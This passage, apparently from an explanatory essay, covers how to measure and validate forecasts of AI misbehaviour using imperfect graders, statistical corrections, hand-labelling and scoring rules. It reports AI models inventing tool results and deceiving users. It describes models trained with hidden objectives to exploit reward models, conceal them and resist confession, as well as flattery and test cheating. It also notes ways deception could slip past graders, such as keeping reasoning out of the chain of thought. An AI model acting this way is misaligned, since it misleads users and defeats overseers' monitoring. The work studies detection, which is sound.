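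Forecasters also have reason to predict at levels above level 1. One invented search result shows that the behaviour can happen, but a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how often it happens. Terry and colleagues recommend making comparisons at several levels and giving more credit for agreement at the lower ones. For tool deception, a developer could publish predictions for the separate rates as well as the composite, and have people read a sample of the flagged transcripts to see what the labels refer to.

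### Predicting the target or predicting the reading

A plasma simulation can give the density at every point, while a real instrument may record only an average along its line of sight. Physicists can try to work backwards from the average to the density at each point, but small measurement errors can produce large errors in the result. Or they can use the simulation's output to calculate what the instrument would have recorded, including its blurring and limited sensitivity, and compare that with the real reading. This calculation is called a *synthetic diagnostic*.

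OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour follow the same principle. Williams and colleagues produced the forecasts by running a grader on the unreleased model's replies to past messages, then ran the same grader on real conversations after the release. *Deployment Simulation*, OpenAI's summary of the method, presents this repeated measurement as the way to validate the forecasts.

Using the same grader on simulated and real replies makes the comparison fairer. If the grader misses half of all lies about tools in both sets, the forecast isn't penalised for those misses. But the comparison also doesn't reveal them. If 200 in every 100,000 replies contain such a lie, both in the simulation and in real use, a grader with 50% recall and no false positives would flag 100 each time. The forecast would match the grader's count exactly, but the true number of lies would be twice as high. The error could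 be larger if real tool logs are messier than simulated ones, because the grader might miss more lies in them. With 400 lies per 100,000 replies in real use and a recall of only 25% there, it would still flag 100.

Terry and colleagues warn that synthetic diagnostics are themselves models and need validation. Because these diagnostics combine and process their inputs, they can also make chance agreement more likely.

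A forecaster therefore has to choose between predicting the target, here how often the model deceives people, and predicting the grader's reading, for example "A grader will flag 100 per 100,000 replies". Anyone with the same grader and similar conversations can check the second kind of prediction soon after release. A clear miss shows that something in the simulation was wrong. A hit shows that the method can predict this grader's output for this kind of traffic, but it doesn't establish the actual rate of deception.

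"The model will deceive users in 200 per 100,000 replies" is a forecast of the target itself, and is closer to what users and regulators want to know. Checking it requires estimating the grader's recall and false-positive rate and correcting for them, which adds uncertainty. If the corrected figure differs from the forecast, either the forecast or the correction could be wrong.

A developer can register predictions of both the rate the grader will measure and the true rate, stating the recall and false-positive rate it used to calculate one from the other. If someone later shows that the grader misses more than the developer assumed, readers can recalculate the true rate without repeating the experiment. The prediction of the measured rate can still be checked separately.

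### Surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers have long replaced outcomes they care about with ones they can measure sooner. Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, describes such a substitute as an event during a disease that researchers believe comes before the outcome they care about. Her example of a good one is high blood pressure. Lowering it brings a patient no immediate benefit, but trials have shown that doing so reduces heart attacks and strokes, so researchers testing a new drug for high blood pressure only had to show that it lowered blood pressure.

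Irregular heartbeats seemed to be a similarly good surrogate. After a heart attack, patients with certain irregular beats were more likely to die, and some drugs suppressed those beats. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), in the late 1980s, researchers gave patients either such drugs or a placebo, and more patients died on the drugs than on the placebo. The link between irregular beats and death was not enough to show that suppressing the beats with these drugs would save lives.

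The statistician Ross Prentice published a stricter criterion in 1989. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, he wanted a test for "no effect" on the surrogate to be a valid test for "no effect" on the true outcome as well. His central condition is

λ(*t* | *S*, *Z*) = λ(*t* | *S*).

Here λ is the rate at which patients reach the true outcome at time *t*, *S* is the surrogate's history up to then, and *Z* is the treatment they received. The equation means that once a doctor knows the surrogate's history, knowing the treatment gives no further information about the patient's risk. The drugs in CAST did not meet this condition. They reduced the irregular beats but increased deaths, so they must have affected the risk in some way the heartbeat record did not capture.

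*Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, states Prentice's criteria as four conditions. The treatment must significantly improve the true outcome; it must significantly improve the surrogate; the two must be correlated; and the treatment's effect on the true outcome must stop being statistically significant after researchers adjust for the surrogate. The last condition has a weakness, since an effect can also lose significance when a trial has too few patients. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* objects that the criteria in effect require a perfect surrogate, which it calls a very high and probably unrealistic standard.

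Prentice's criterion is still useful for judging an AI proxy. Suppose the treatment is a new training method, the surrogate is the rate at which a grader flags deception, and the true outcome is how often the model deceives users. The criterion would require two models with the same flag rate to deceive users equally often, whichever method trained them. A method that taught the model to keep incriminating reasoning out of its chain of thought would violate this condition. A strong correlation between flag rate and deception across older models would not reveal the problem, because none of them were trained this way.

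Researchers cannot validate a surrogate without measuring the true outcome at least some of the time. *Considerations for using potential surrogate endpoints in cancer screening trials* recommends using a surrogate only if it would make a trial substantially shorter, smaller or cheaper, and says researchers should still record deaths from the cancer. For a deception grader, the closest equivalent would be checking a random sample of replies by hand after every release, including replies the grader did not flag.

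### When an imperfect proxy is good enough

Many AI benchmarks would do badly by these standards. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences. Of these, 78.2% defined what they claimed to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Questions came entirely from easily obtained material in 12.3% and partly from such material in another 27.0%.

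When two of the review's experts read the same article, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). The review's sample also leaves out tests that AI companies released without peer review, including many of those in their safety reports.

The most common failure seems to be that a benchmark measures something other than its target. Desai and colleagues found that rankings of models on reasoning benchmarks matched rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as well as they matched rankings on other reasoning benchmarks. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept, such as bias or refusal of harmful requests, often agreed only weakly. Having a language model as the grader was a strong predictor that two benchmarks would rank models alike, and measuring the same concept added nothing to the prediction. When the researchers divided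 scoring formats more finely, the concept did matter, but only about half as much as the format.

Some of these problems may not come from the benchmarks themselves. Desai and colleagues point out that "safety" may cover several separate things, in which case good tests of it need not agree. They also did not control for general ability, which could make a strong model do well at both knowledge and reasoning even if the two are distinct. Too little spread in scores was a less common problem, and led them to exclude four of the 56 benchmarks. But they measured spread as the gap between the best model and the median one, in a set that included very small models, so a benchmark could pass without separating the best models from each other.

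A proxy with known errors can still show which of two models has the higher true rate if the measured difference is large enough. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the measured rate of misstated or invented tool results rose from 65 to 206.8 per 100,000 replies. Suppose, for illustration, that the grader was known to catch between 50% and 100% of true cases for each model, with at most 30 false flags per 100,000 replies. The true rate would then be between 35 and 130 for GPT-5.2 and between about 177 and 414 for GPT-5.4. These ranges don't overlap, so GPT-5.4 would have the higher true rate for any grader errors within those limits. Sampling error would widen the ranges a little.

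The same grader's results were too uncertain to show whether a smaller change was real. The rate of statements flagged as untrue according to the model's own reasoning rose from 267.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 322.3 for GPT-5.4. With the same assumed errors, the true rate would lie between about 238 and 535 for GPT-5.2 and between about 292 and 645 for GPT-5.4, so it could have risen or fallen. If the grader made the same errors on both models, the increase in flags would mean a real increase in untrue statements. Checking this would require testing the grader on each model's replies.

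## Testing and correcting the instrument that labels behaviour

To test a grader, people label a sample of replies by hand and compare their labels with the grader's. This gives estimates of the grader's recall and false-positive rate, which a developer can use to correct the rate the grader reports. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends doing this for *judges*, which are language models that grade other models. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978, and it also applies to medical screening tests, which likewise miss some cases and raise false alarms.

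### Recovering the true rate

Collecting the terms in *d*, the share of replies that are deceptive, turns the earlier formula for the flagged share into

flagged share = false-positive rate + *d* × (recall − false-positive rate),

and solving for *d* gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

*d* = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

Suppose a grader has a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.0001, or one false alarm per 10,000 harmless replies. If 10 in every 100,000 replies are deceptive, it flags 9 of them and about 10 harmless ones, for a total of about 19. If the true rate doubles to 20, it flags 18 deceptive replies and about 10 harmless ones, for a total of about 28. The total rises by only about 50%, so a forecaster who correctly predicted a doubling would seem to have overestimated the increase. Subtracting the 10 false alarms from each total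 and dividing by 0.9 recovers the true rates of 10 and 20.

When the thing measured is common, the measured rate can be too high or too low. Lee and colleagues describe a grader that accepts 90% of correct answers but also 30% of wrong ones. It would give a model that is right 40% of the time a score of 54%, and one that is right 90% of the time a score of 84%, so a gap of 50 points shrinks to 30. In simulations with this grader and 200 hand-labelled answers, confidence intervals based on the raw scores almost never contained the true score, while those based on the corrected scores contained it about 95% of the time, as intended.

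### How much hand-checking a rare behaviour needs

A developer never knows the false-positive rate exactly. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 harmless replies and find that the grader wrongly flagged one. The best estimate is 10 per 100,000, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.25 to 56. If the grader flags 19 per 100,000 replies, the low end of that interval implies a true rate of about 21. The high end is above the flagged rate, so every flag could be a false alarm and the true rate could be zero.

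Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty. If *F* is the flagged share among *n* replies, *f* the false-positive rate measured on *m*₀ harmless replies, and *r* the recall measured on *m*₁ deceptive ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[*F*(1 − *F*)/*n* + (1 − *d*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *d*² *r*(1 − *r*)/*m*₁] / (*r* − *f*)².

Suppose the grader in the example above labels a million replies, and reviewers check it on 10,000 harmless replies and 100 deceptive ones. Uncertainty about recall then contributes a standard error of only 0.3 per 100,000, and the limited number of machine labels contributes 1.5. Uncertainty about the false-positive rate contributes 11, which is more than the true rate of 10. The reviewers could have done about as well by ignoring the grader and counting the deceptive replies in a random sample of 10,000. Measuring the false-positive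 rate to within 20% would take nearly a million hand-checked replies.

Reading only the replies that the grader flagged takes much less work. In the example, 9 of every 19 flags are correct. If reviewers read 500 flagged replies, they can estimate the rate of correctly flagged deception as 9 per 100,000, give or take about 0.8. They need to repeat this for each model, because the share of correct flags depends on how common deception is. If the true rate fell to 5 per 100,000, that share would drop from 47% to 31% with the same grader.

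Reviewers who read only flagged replies learn nothing about the deceptive replies that the grader missed. Even if they read 10,000 unflagged replies and found no deception, they could not rule out a rate of about 30 per 100,000 among unflagged replies. No formula can make up for the cases missing from the flags. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that checked the work of AI agents handling transactions and flagged nothing in one batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When a grader flags nothing, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives zero or a negative number, however low the grader's recall.

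It is easy to put the wrong recall into the formula, which needs the share of individual defective turns that the grader caught. The same study's estimate of about 20% was the share of *patterns* of defect caught, so the study presents its corrected figures, three to six times the reported ones, as rough illustrations.

### Comparing two models with one grader

Hand-labelling is expensive, so developers may want to measure a grader's errors once and apply the result to every model. Lee and colleagues show that this works if the grader's errors depend only on whether a reply is truly good or bad. But a newer model might word its false claims more carefully, so that the grader misses more of them. Suppose an old model deceives in 100 of every 100,000 replies and a new one in 150. If the grader catches 80% of the old model's deception and 40% of the new one's, with no false alarms, it flags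 80 replies from the old model and 60 from the new one. Dividing both counts by the old model's 80% catch rate gives estimates of 100 and 75, so the new model appears more honest even though it deceives more often.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind in real data. Two language models graded answers from two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro. Fiedler measured the graders by recall minus false-positive rate, known as *Youden's J*, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags good and bad answers equally often. On biology questions, the grader Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, with an interval that included zero. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores using shared error rates, one comparison wrongly ranked the better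 model as worse, with apparent confidence.

The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any mismatch between the models. In a simulation where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, using shared error rates made the comparison worse than using the raw labels. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting it with its uncertainty, though this takes much of the labour that sharing error rates was meant to save. If the confidence interval for the difference in J includes zero, that does not prove that sharing is safe, because a small sample can easily miss a real difference.

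If developers know roughly how a grader's errors vary, they can account for this variation in the estimate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the grader's true- and false-positive rates into a constrained statistical model and can let the grader's performance differ between kinds of output.

### Combining a few human labels with many machine labels

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) uses hand labels to correct the grader's average error directly, without separate estimates of recall and false-positive rate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have a few trusted measurements and many machine predictions, as in studies of protein structure. For a rate, the estimate is

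(1/*N*) Σ *f*(*X̃ᵢ*) − (1/*n*) Σ [*f*(*Xᵢ*) − *Yᵢ*].

Here *f* is the grader's label (1 for a flag, 0 otherwise) and *Y* is the human label. The first average covers the *N* replies that only the grader has labelled. The second covers the *n* replies that both have labelled, and it measures how far the grader's flag rate exceeds the human one. Subtracting it removes the grader's bias on average, however inaccurate the grader is.

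Suppose a grader checks 100,000 reports by coding agents and flags 12% of them for leaving out a known obstacle. People then read another 1,000 reports drawn at random from the same source and find an omission in 100 of them. The grader misses 20 of those 100 and wrongly flags 50 sound reports, so it flags 130 in total. Its rate is therefore 3 percentage points too high in this sample, and the PPI estimate is 12% − 3% = 9%.

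The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 √(σ²₍f−Y₎/*n* + σ²₍f₎/*N*), where σ²₍f−Y₎ is the variance of the grader's errors and σ²₍f₎ is the variance of its labels. In the example, the margin is 1.6 points. The human labels alone would give 10%, plus or minus 1.9 points, so the 100,000 machine labels narrowed the interval only slightly. The machine labels cost little, but nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 1,000 reports that people read.

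With a poor grader, plain PPI can give a wider interval than human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by choosing how much weight to give the machine labels. The best weight in the example is about 0.59, which moves the estimate to 9.4% and narrows the interval to plus or minus 1.4 points. If the grader's labels were useless, the weight would be close to zero.

PPI needs a hand-labelled sample that resembles the replies being graded. Lee and colleagues show that PPI can give the wrong rate when the sample differs, for instance because someone collected difficult cases to study the grader's mistakes. Their grader has 90% recall and a 30% false-positive rate. Suppose the true rate is 50% in the replies of interest but 25% in the hand-labelled sample. The grader's estimate is 60% for the replies and 20 points too high for the sample, so PPI subtracts 20 points from 60% and gives 40%. The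 Rogan-Gladen correction still gives 50%, as long as recall and the false-positive rate are the same in both sets. The better method therefore depends on whether the developer has more reason to trust that the sample is representative or that the error rates are stable.

Both methods can also mislead if a developer rewrites the grader's instructions until its labels match the human ones, and then measures the grader's errors against those same human labels. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that this reuse makes the errors look too small and the confidence intervals too narrow. A developer needs one hand-labelled set for improving the grader and another for testing it.

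### How much work a grader can save

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that how far machine labels can replace human ones is limited by ρ, the correlation between the grader's labels and the true ones. When the hand-labelled replies are a random sample, adding machine labels by the best unbiased method helps at most as much as multiplying the number of human labels by 1/(1 − ρ²). For the coding reports above, ρ² is about 0.44, so the 1,000 human labels combined with machine labels are at most as useful as about 1,800 human labels alone.

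The main result concerns new models that may be better than the grader. If the grader agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the new model performs well, then ρ² is at most one half. The multiplier is then at most two, so even unlimited machine labels can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

This limit affects rare misbehaviour more than one might expect. A model that deceives in 10 of every 100,000 replies behaves well 99.99% of the time. The grader with 90% recall and one false alarm per 10,000 harmless replies labels about 99.989% of that model's replies correctly. That is slightly below 99.99%, so the limit applies, and the human labels are worth at most about 1.7 times their number.

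Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' replies. The multiplier stayed below two, often well below, except when leading models graded a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. The multiplier also slightly exceeded two for a model moderately weaker than the grader when the grader reported a probability instead of a yes or no. These experiments used models from 2024. Today's graders are more accurate, but so are the models they grade, and the limit depends on how the two compare.

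In Lee and colleagues' more recent test, seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, predicted which of two chatbot replies people preferred. None was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat an estimate from the same number of human labels alone. Their formula implies that a grader equally accurate on both kinds of case must be right at least 85% of the time for the correction to help, even under the most favourable conditions. The small model GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

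Developers often justify a grader by how often it agrees with people. Dorner and colleagues show that this is weak evidence, because a grader with 90% agreement can still put a score off by 10 points in either direction if all its errors go the same way. In one test, they created a set of hypothetical models by replacing more and more of a Claude model's wrong MMLU answers with right ones. They then scored these models using GPT-4's answers, 84% of which were correct, as the answer key. The models ranked in exactly the reverse order of their true accuracy, because a corrected answer counted as wrong whenever GPT-4 had missed that question.

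The limit is less of a problem when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For example, a grader can compare the model's reply with a log of what a search tool returned, which may be easier than doing the research. Graders that judge whether a model meant to mislead have no such log. The limit also assumes that reviewers choose replies at random. Reviewers can avoid that assumption by reading mostly flagged replies, but this leaves the cases that weren't flagged uncounted.

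### When the human labels disagree

All these corrections treat the human label as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or that some accepted procedure settles their disagreements. But reviewers may not agree on what counts as deception.

Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 for estimating the error rates of several observers when nobody knows the right answer. Applied to AI graders, it starts with a guess at each reply's true label, such as the majority vote. It then estimates each grader's recall and false-positive rate as if those guesses were true, and uses these rates to recalculate the probability that each reply is deceptive. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing. Statisticians call this a *latent-class model* because nobody observes each reply's true class.

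Three graders can produce eight combinations of yes-or-no labels. The frequencies of these combinations add up to 1, so only seven of them are independent. That is just enough to estimate three recalls, three false-positive rates and the true rate, if the graders do better than chance. Two graders give only three independent frequencies for five unknowns, so the method can't estimate them without further information.

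The calculation also requires the graders to make their mistakes independently among replies with the same true label. Suppose 1,000 replies are deceptive and three graders each catch 60% of them, with no false alarms. If their misses are independent, all three flag about 216 of the replies, exactly two flag 432, exactly one flags 288, and all three miss 64. Researchers can infer the number missed by all three from how the graders' flags overlap on the other 936.

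Now suppose all three graders catch the same 600 replies, because the other 400 leave no trace in the model's written reasoning. The graders agree perfectly, so the method estimates that each has a recall of 100% and that only 600 replies are deceptive. Adding more graders would help reveal a blind spot that only some of them share, but not one they all share. This is a serious problem when the graders are language models, which often learn from similar text. Dorner and colleagues cite earlier research showing that different classifiers tend to make very similar predictions. Human reviewers who follow the same written instructions may also share blind spots.

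Latent-class models assume that each reply has one true label, even if nobody knows it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, consider cases where more than one label is reasonable. The usual practice is to make each person choose a single label and combine the choices into one "gold" label per item, which hides the difference between a clear case and an ambiguous one.

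This can lead a developer to choose the worse grader. Suppose 60 of 100 replies are clear cases and the other 40 could reasonably be labelled either deceptive or harmless, but reviewers who have to choose one label call all 40 harmless. A grader that gets 10 of the clear cases wrong and calls all 40 borderline replies harmless agrees with the gold labels 90% of the time. A second grader gets every clear case right but calls 20 of the borderline replies deceptive, so it scores only 80%, even though all of its labels are reasonable.

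Guerdan and colleagues propose asking people to mark every label they consider reasonable and comparing these sets with the grader's. They tested this on eleven rating tasks with nine commercial language models. Selecting graders by their agreement with people on forced-choice ratings, which allow only one label, led to worse selections for practical uses such as filtering content or estimating how common something is. Their method improved the selected grader's performance by up to 31%.

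For a prediction about deception, a developer could publish a range. If 3% of replies are clearly deceptive and another 2% are open to dispute, the rate is between 3% and 5%, depending on the definition of deception. Labelling more replies could make both ends of this range more precise, but it wouldn't settle whether the disputed replies are deceptive.

### Planting a known behaviour

If human reviewers and graders both miss the same kind of deception, comparing their labels will not reveal it. Researchers can instead create the behaviour themselves, so that they know the right answer, and then test whether somebody else can find it.

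In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores from *reward models*, the programs that score a model's replies during training. The model did whatever it believed these programs favoured, even when users would not want it. It also exploited flaws in the reward models that it had not been trained to exploit, which suggests that it had learned a general aim as well as specific exploits. At first it readily disclosed this aim, so the researchers trained it not to.

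They then gave the model and a representative part of its training data to four teams who did not know what was wrong with it. The teams' methods included studying the training data and trying to provoke revealing behaviour. Three of the four found the hidden objective. This shows people can find a concealed objective under these conditions, but four teams and one model are far too few to estimate a success rate. The teams also knew they were looking for something, and auditors outside a company may not see the training data.

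People who have learned the answer can't repeat the exercise, so later researchers replaced them with AI agents. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model flattered its users, another subtly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy, and a third gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. They built four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess.

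An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if another language model judged that any of the ten was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools:

| Tools given to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
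| Chat, plus making the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus forcing replies to begin with chosen words, tried many ways | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus summaries from an automated auditing program, Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus altering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Some tools distracted the agent and made it perform worse. Models that the researchers had steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. In other cases the agent had the evidence but didn't draw the right conclusion. For a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool's output pointed to competitive programming problems, yet the agent tested the model only with general coding questions.

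These success rates resemble recall, but they are calculated over whole models, so they can't replace a grader's recall in the Rogan-Gladen correction, which concerns single replies. They also don't measure false alarms, because every model had a planted behaviour and the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. A regulator who used such an agent would need to know how often it reports a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

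The main objection to planted behaviours is that they may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they trained each behaviour into the model separately, and cite research showing that such narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's internals. A fault that emerges gradually during ordinary training might be spread more widely.

In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, the agent's success depended heavily on how the behaviour had been planted. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time when the model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing, but only 22.2% of the time when the model had learned from examples of the behaviour and had received the stronger training. In the second group, no tool raised success by more than 2.1 points over ordinary chat, although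 continuing plain text had worked more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents. The researchers say nobody knows which version best resembles a future model whose fault arose naturally.

Planted behaviours could also be *harder* to find than natural ones. The researchers trained their models to resist questioning, whereas a natural habit such as flattery may appear in ordinary conversation. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which replicates Anthropic's model, argues that the planted fault is realistic because leading models already exploit flaws in reward models, for instance by telling users what they want to hear. This makes the aim plausible, but it doesn't show that a natural version would be equally easy to detect.

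Developers can use the same approach to estimate a grader's recall on single replies, by inserting false claims into real transcripts and counting how many it flags. This estimate will be too high if natural deception is subtler than the planted claims. Suppose the grader flags 90% of planted claims but only 45% of natural ones. If it correctly flags 9 real cases per 100,000 replies, correcting for the 90% recall gives an estimated rate of 10 per 100,000, when the true rate is 20. Planting claims of varying subtlety would at least show how quickly recall falls as the claims become harder to spot, and the developer could then report a range for the true rate.

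## Scoring a prediction against an uncertain measurement

A grader's counts are still only an estimate after a developer corrects them, and the choice of score can change which forecaster comes closest to that estimate. Suppose Ana and Ben forecast how often a new model will misbehave in each of four ways, and the developer then checks 100,000 replies. "No change" is a baseline that repeats the previous model's rates. The numbers are invented, and all are per 100,000 replies.

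| Behaviour | Measured | Ana | Ben | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented tool results | 200 | 210 | 300 | 180 |
| False claims of background work | 100 | 90 | 150 | 120 |
| Harassment | 50 | 55 | 75 | 45 |
| Extremism | 8 | 1 | 12 | 6 |

Ana is close on the three common behaviours and far too low on the rare one. Ben is 50% too high on everything. Five common scores rank them as follows, with the better of the two in bold:

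| Score | Ana | Ben | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | **8.0** | 44.8 | 11.8 |
| Multiplicative error (geometric mean) | 1.79x | **1.50x** | 1.19x |
| Correlation of the logarithms | 0.982 | **1.000** | 0.995 |
| Log loss above the minimum | **2.7** | 8.5 | 0.9 |
| Difference divided by combined uncertainty | 1.34 | **0.65** | 0.92 |

*Absolute error* is the gap between the forecast and the measured rate. It suits decisions whose cost depends on the number of cases, such as how many people to hire to review complaints. Ana's forecast for extremism was off by only seven cases, so it adds little to her absolute error.

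*Multiplicative error* treats that miss as eightfold. It is the better choice when a rare behaviour matters as much as a common one. It cannot be computed when the measured count is zero, because that would require dividing by zero. Williams and colleagues therefore used (*K* + ½)/(*N* + 1) as the rate when they counted *K* cases in *N* replies. Zero cases in 100,000 replies becomes a rate of about 0.5 per 100,000, so a forecast of 5 per 100,000 counts as a tenfold miss, even though another sample might have contained a few cases.

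*Correlation* measures whether the forecasts rise and fall with the measured rates, which is enough to decide which behaviour to investigate first. Ben's correlation is perfect because multiplying every rate by 1.5 doesn't change it.

*Log loss* suits the choice of whose probabilities to rely on in general. If a forecaster gives each reply a probability *p* of misbehaviour, the loss is

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)].

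The table gives the average amount by which this exceeds the loss of a perfect forecast. For Ben's forecast of 300 invented tool results, the excess is 18.9, about twice Ana's on extremism, because a sample of this size gives much stronger evidence against his forecast than against hers. A forecaster who gives a behaviour zero probability has an infinite loss if it happens even once.

The last score divides each difference by the combined uncertainty of forecast and measurement, squares the results, averages them and takes the square root. It helps a developer decide whether a miss is too large to be due to chance, and so whether to look for a fault in the forecasting method. Ben gets the better, lower score because he stated a standard error of 50% on each forecast, while Ana stated 10%. If the score used only the measurement's sampling error, Ana would score 1.43 and Ben 4.73. Forecasters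 can improve this score by stating larger uncertainties, so it needs to be used with another score that favours narrow forecasts.

### What noise does to the ranking

Let θ be the true rate, *x* a forecast and *y* = θ + *e* the measured rate. If the error *e* averages zero and is independent of the forecast, the expected squared error is

E[(*y* − *x*)²] = (θ − *x*)² + σ²,

where σ² is the variance of *e*. The term that mixes *e* with the forecast's error averages zero. Noise therefore adds the same σ² to every forecaster's expected score, and their order stays the same.

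For example, suppose the true rate is 100, the two forecasts are 90 and 120, and the noise in the measurement has a standard deviation of 30. The forecasts' squared errors are 100 and 400 against the true rate, and average 1,000 and 1,300 against the measured rate. The better forecaster still has the lower error on average, but often loses a single comparison. If the noise is normally distributed, the measured rate will be above 105, and so closer to the worse forecast, about 43% of the time. Over 100 independent comparisons like this one, the worse forecaster has about a 5% chance of having the lower average squared error. If the standard deviation were 15, that chance would be below 0.1%.

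Hoga and Dimitriadis (2021), in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error*, proved that more precise proxies make it easier to detect differences in forecasters' accuracy. They tested this on forecasts of American economic growth, which statisticians can only estimate. Forecasts made one quarter ahead should be more accurate than those made two or four quarters ahead, and the evidence that they were was stronger when the researchers used the more precise measure of growth.

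The argument fails if the forecast and the measurement share an error, as they do when the same grader produces both. The shared error favours the developer over an outsider who estimates the true rate some other way.

Absolute error can rank a wrong forecast above a correct one even when the measurement noise is unbiased. Suppose a behaviour has a true rate of 0.6 per 100,000 replies and the developer checks 100,000 replies. About 55% of such samples contain no cases. A forecast of zero has an expected absolute error of 0.60, while the correct forecast of 0.6 has 0.66. This happens because forecasting the median minimises expected absolute error, and the median here is zero. Expected squared error is lowest for a forecast of the mean, so it ranks the correct forecast first, at 0.60 against 0.96.

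Scoring forecasts by squared error in logarithms causes a similar problem. Suppose the true rate is 100 and the measurement is equally likely to be 50 or 150. The measurement is right on average, but a forecast of about 87 has the lowest expected error.

### Lessons from a target nobody observes

Economists who forecast volatility, meaning how much an asset's price fluctuates, regularly have to score their forecasts against an uncertain measurement. They define volatility as the variance of the asset's return, which nobody can observe even afterwards. A common proxy is the square of the day's return. It is right on average, but if returns are normally distributed, its standard error is about 1.4 times the variance it estimates.

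Patton (2011), in *Volatility forecast comparison using imperfect volatility proxies*, worked out which scores preserve the ranking of forecasts for any unbiased proxy. In the working version, Patton (2007) examined nine scores that economists had been using and found that only two preserve the ranking. These are squared error and QLIKE, which is ln *x* + *y*/*x*, where *x* is the forecast and *y* the proxy.

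The other seven scores could distort the comparison. When returns were normally distributed and the squared daily return was the proxy, the forecasts they rated best ranged from about a quarter of the true variance to three times it. Absolute error gave the best rating to forecasts less than half the true variance. Researchers had often chosen such scores to keep a few extreme days from dominating the result, but the reduced sensitivity to those days made the scores less reliable with a noisy proxy. A better proxy reduces the distortion. For one of the seven, which compares square roots, the best-rated forecast was 64% of the true variance with daily returns and over 99% with returns measured every five minutes.

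A score passes if the proxy and the forecast appear together only in a term that is linear in the proxy. Squared error expands to *y*² − 2*xy* + *x*², and the term that contains both is linear in *y*. Binomial log loss has this property too, because it can be rewritten as

*K* ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*] − *N* ln(1 − *p*).

Adding noise to the count *K* changes the loss by that noise multiplied by a number that depends only on the forecast. If the noise averages zero and is independent of the forecast, each forecaster's expected loss stays the same, and so does the ranking by expected loss. For this loss, Williams and colleagues calculated their registered score from the raw counts and used multiplicative error only for description.

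Patton also proved that QLIKE is, apart from trivial variations, the only score of this kind that depends only on the ratio of proxy to forecast, so it is a natural replacement for multiplicative error when the measurement is noisy. In the invented example, Ana's QLIKE score is 1.23 and Ben's is 0.07, after subtracting the score of a perfect forecast. Ben therefore ranks better under QLIKE and Ana under log loss, even though unbiased noise distorts neither ranking.

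The same thing happened with real forecasts. Patton compared two standard methods for forecasting the volatility of IBM's shares over 2,500 trading days. RiskMetrics, which gives recent days more weight, scored better under QLIKE, and the difference was statistically significant with the better proxies. A simple average over the previous 60 days scored better under squared error, though not significantly.

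Reschenhofer, Stark and Mangat (2020), in *Volatility forecasts, proxies and loss functions*, used such disagreements to challenge the practice of relying only on scores that pass Patton's test. Their objection doesn't undermine Patton's result, which is about noise. A perfect forecast wins on every such score, but two imperfect forecasts can be wrong in different ways, so someone still has to decide which kind of error matters more. That decision is unnecessary if one forecast is better on the whole family of these scores, which *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) calls *forecast dominance*, but neither Ana's forecast nor Ben's has this property.

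### When the measurement is biased

If a measurement is too high or too low on average by an amount *b*, the expected squared error becomes

(θ + *b* − *x*)² + σ².

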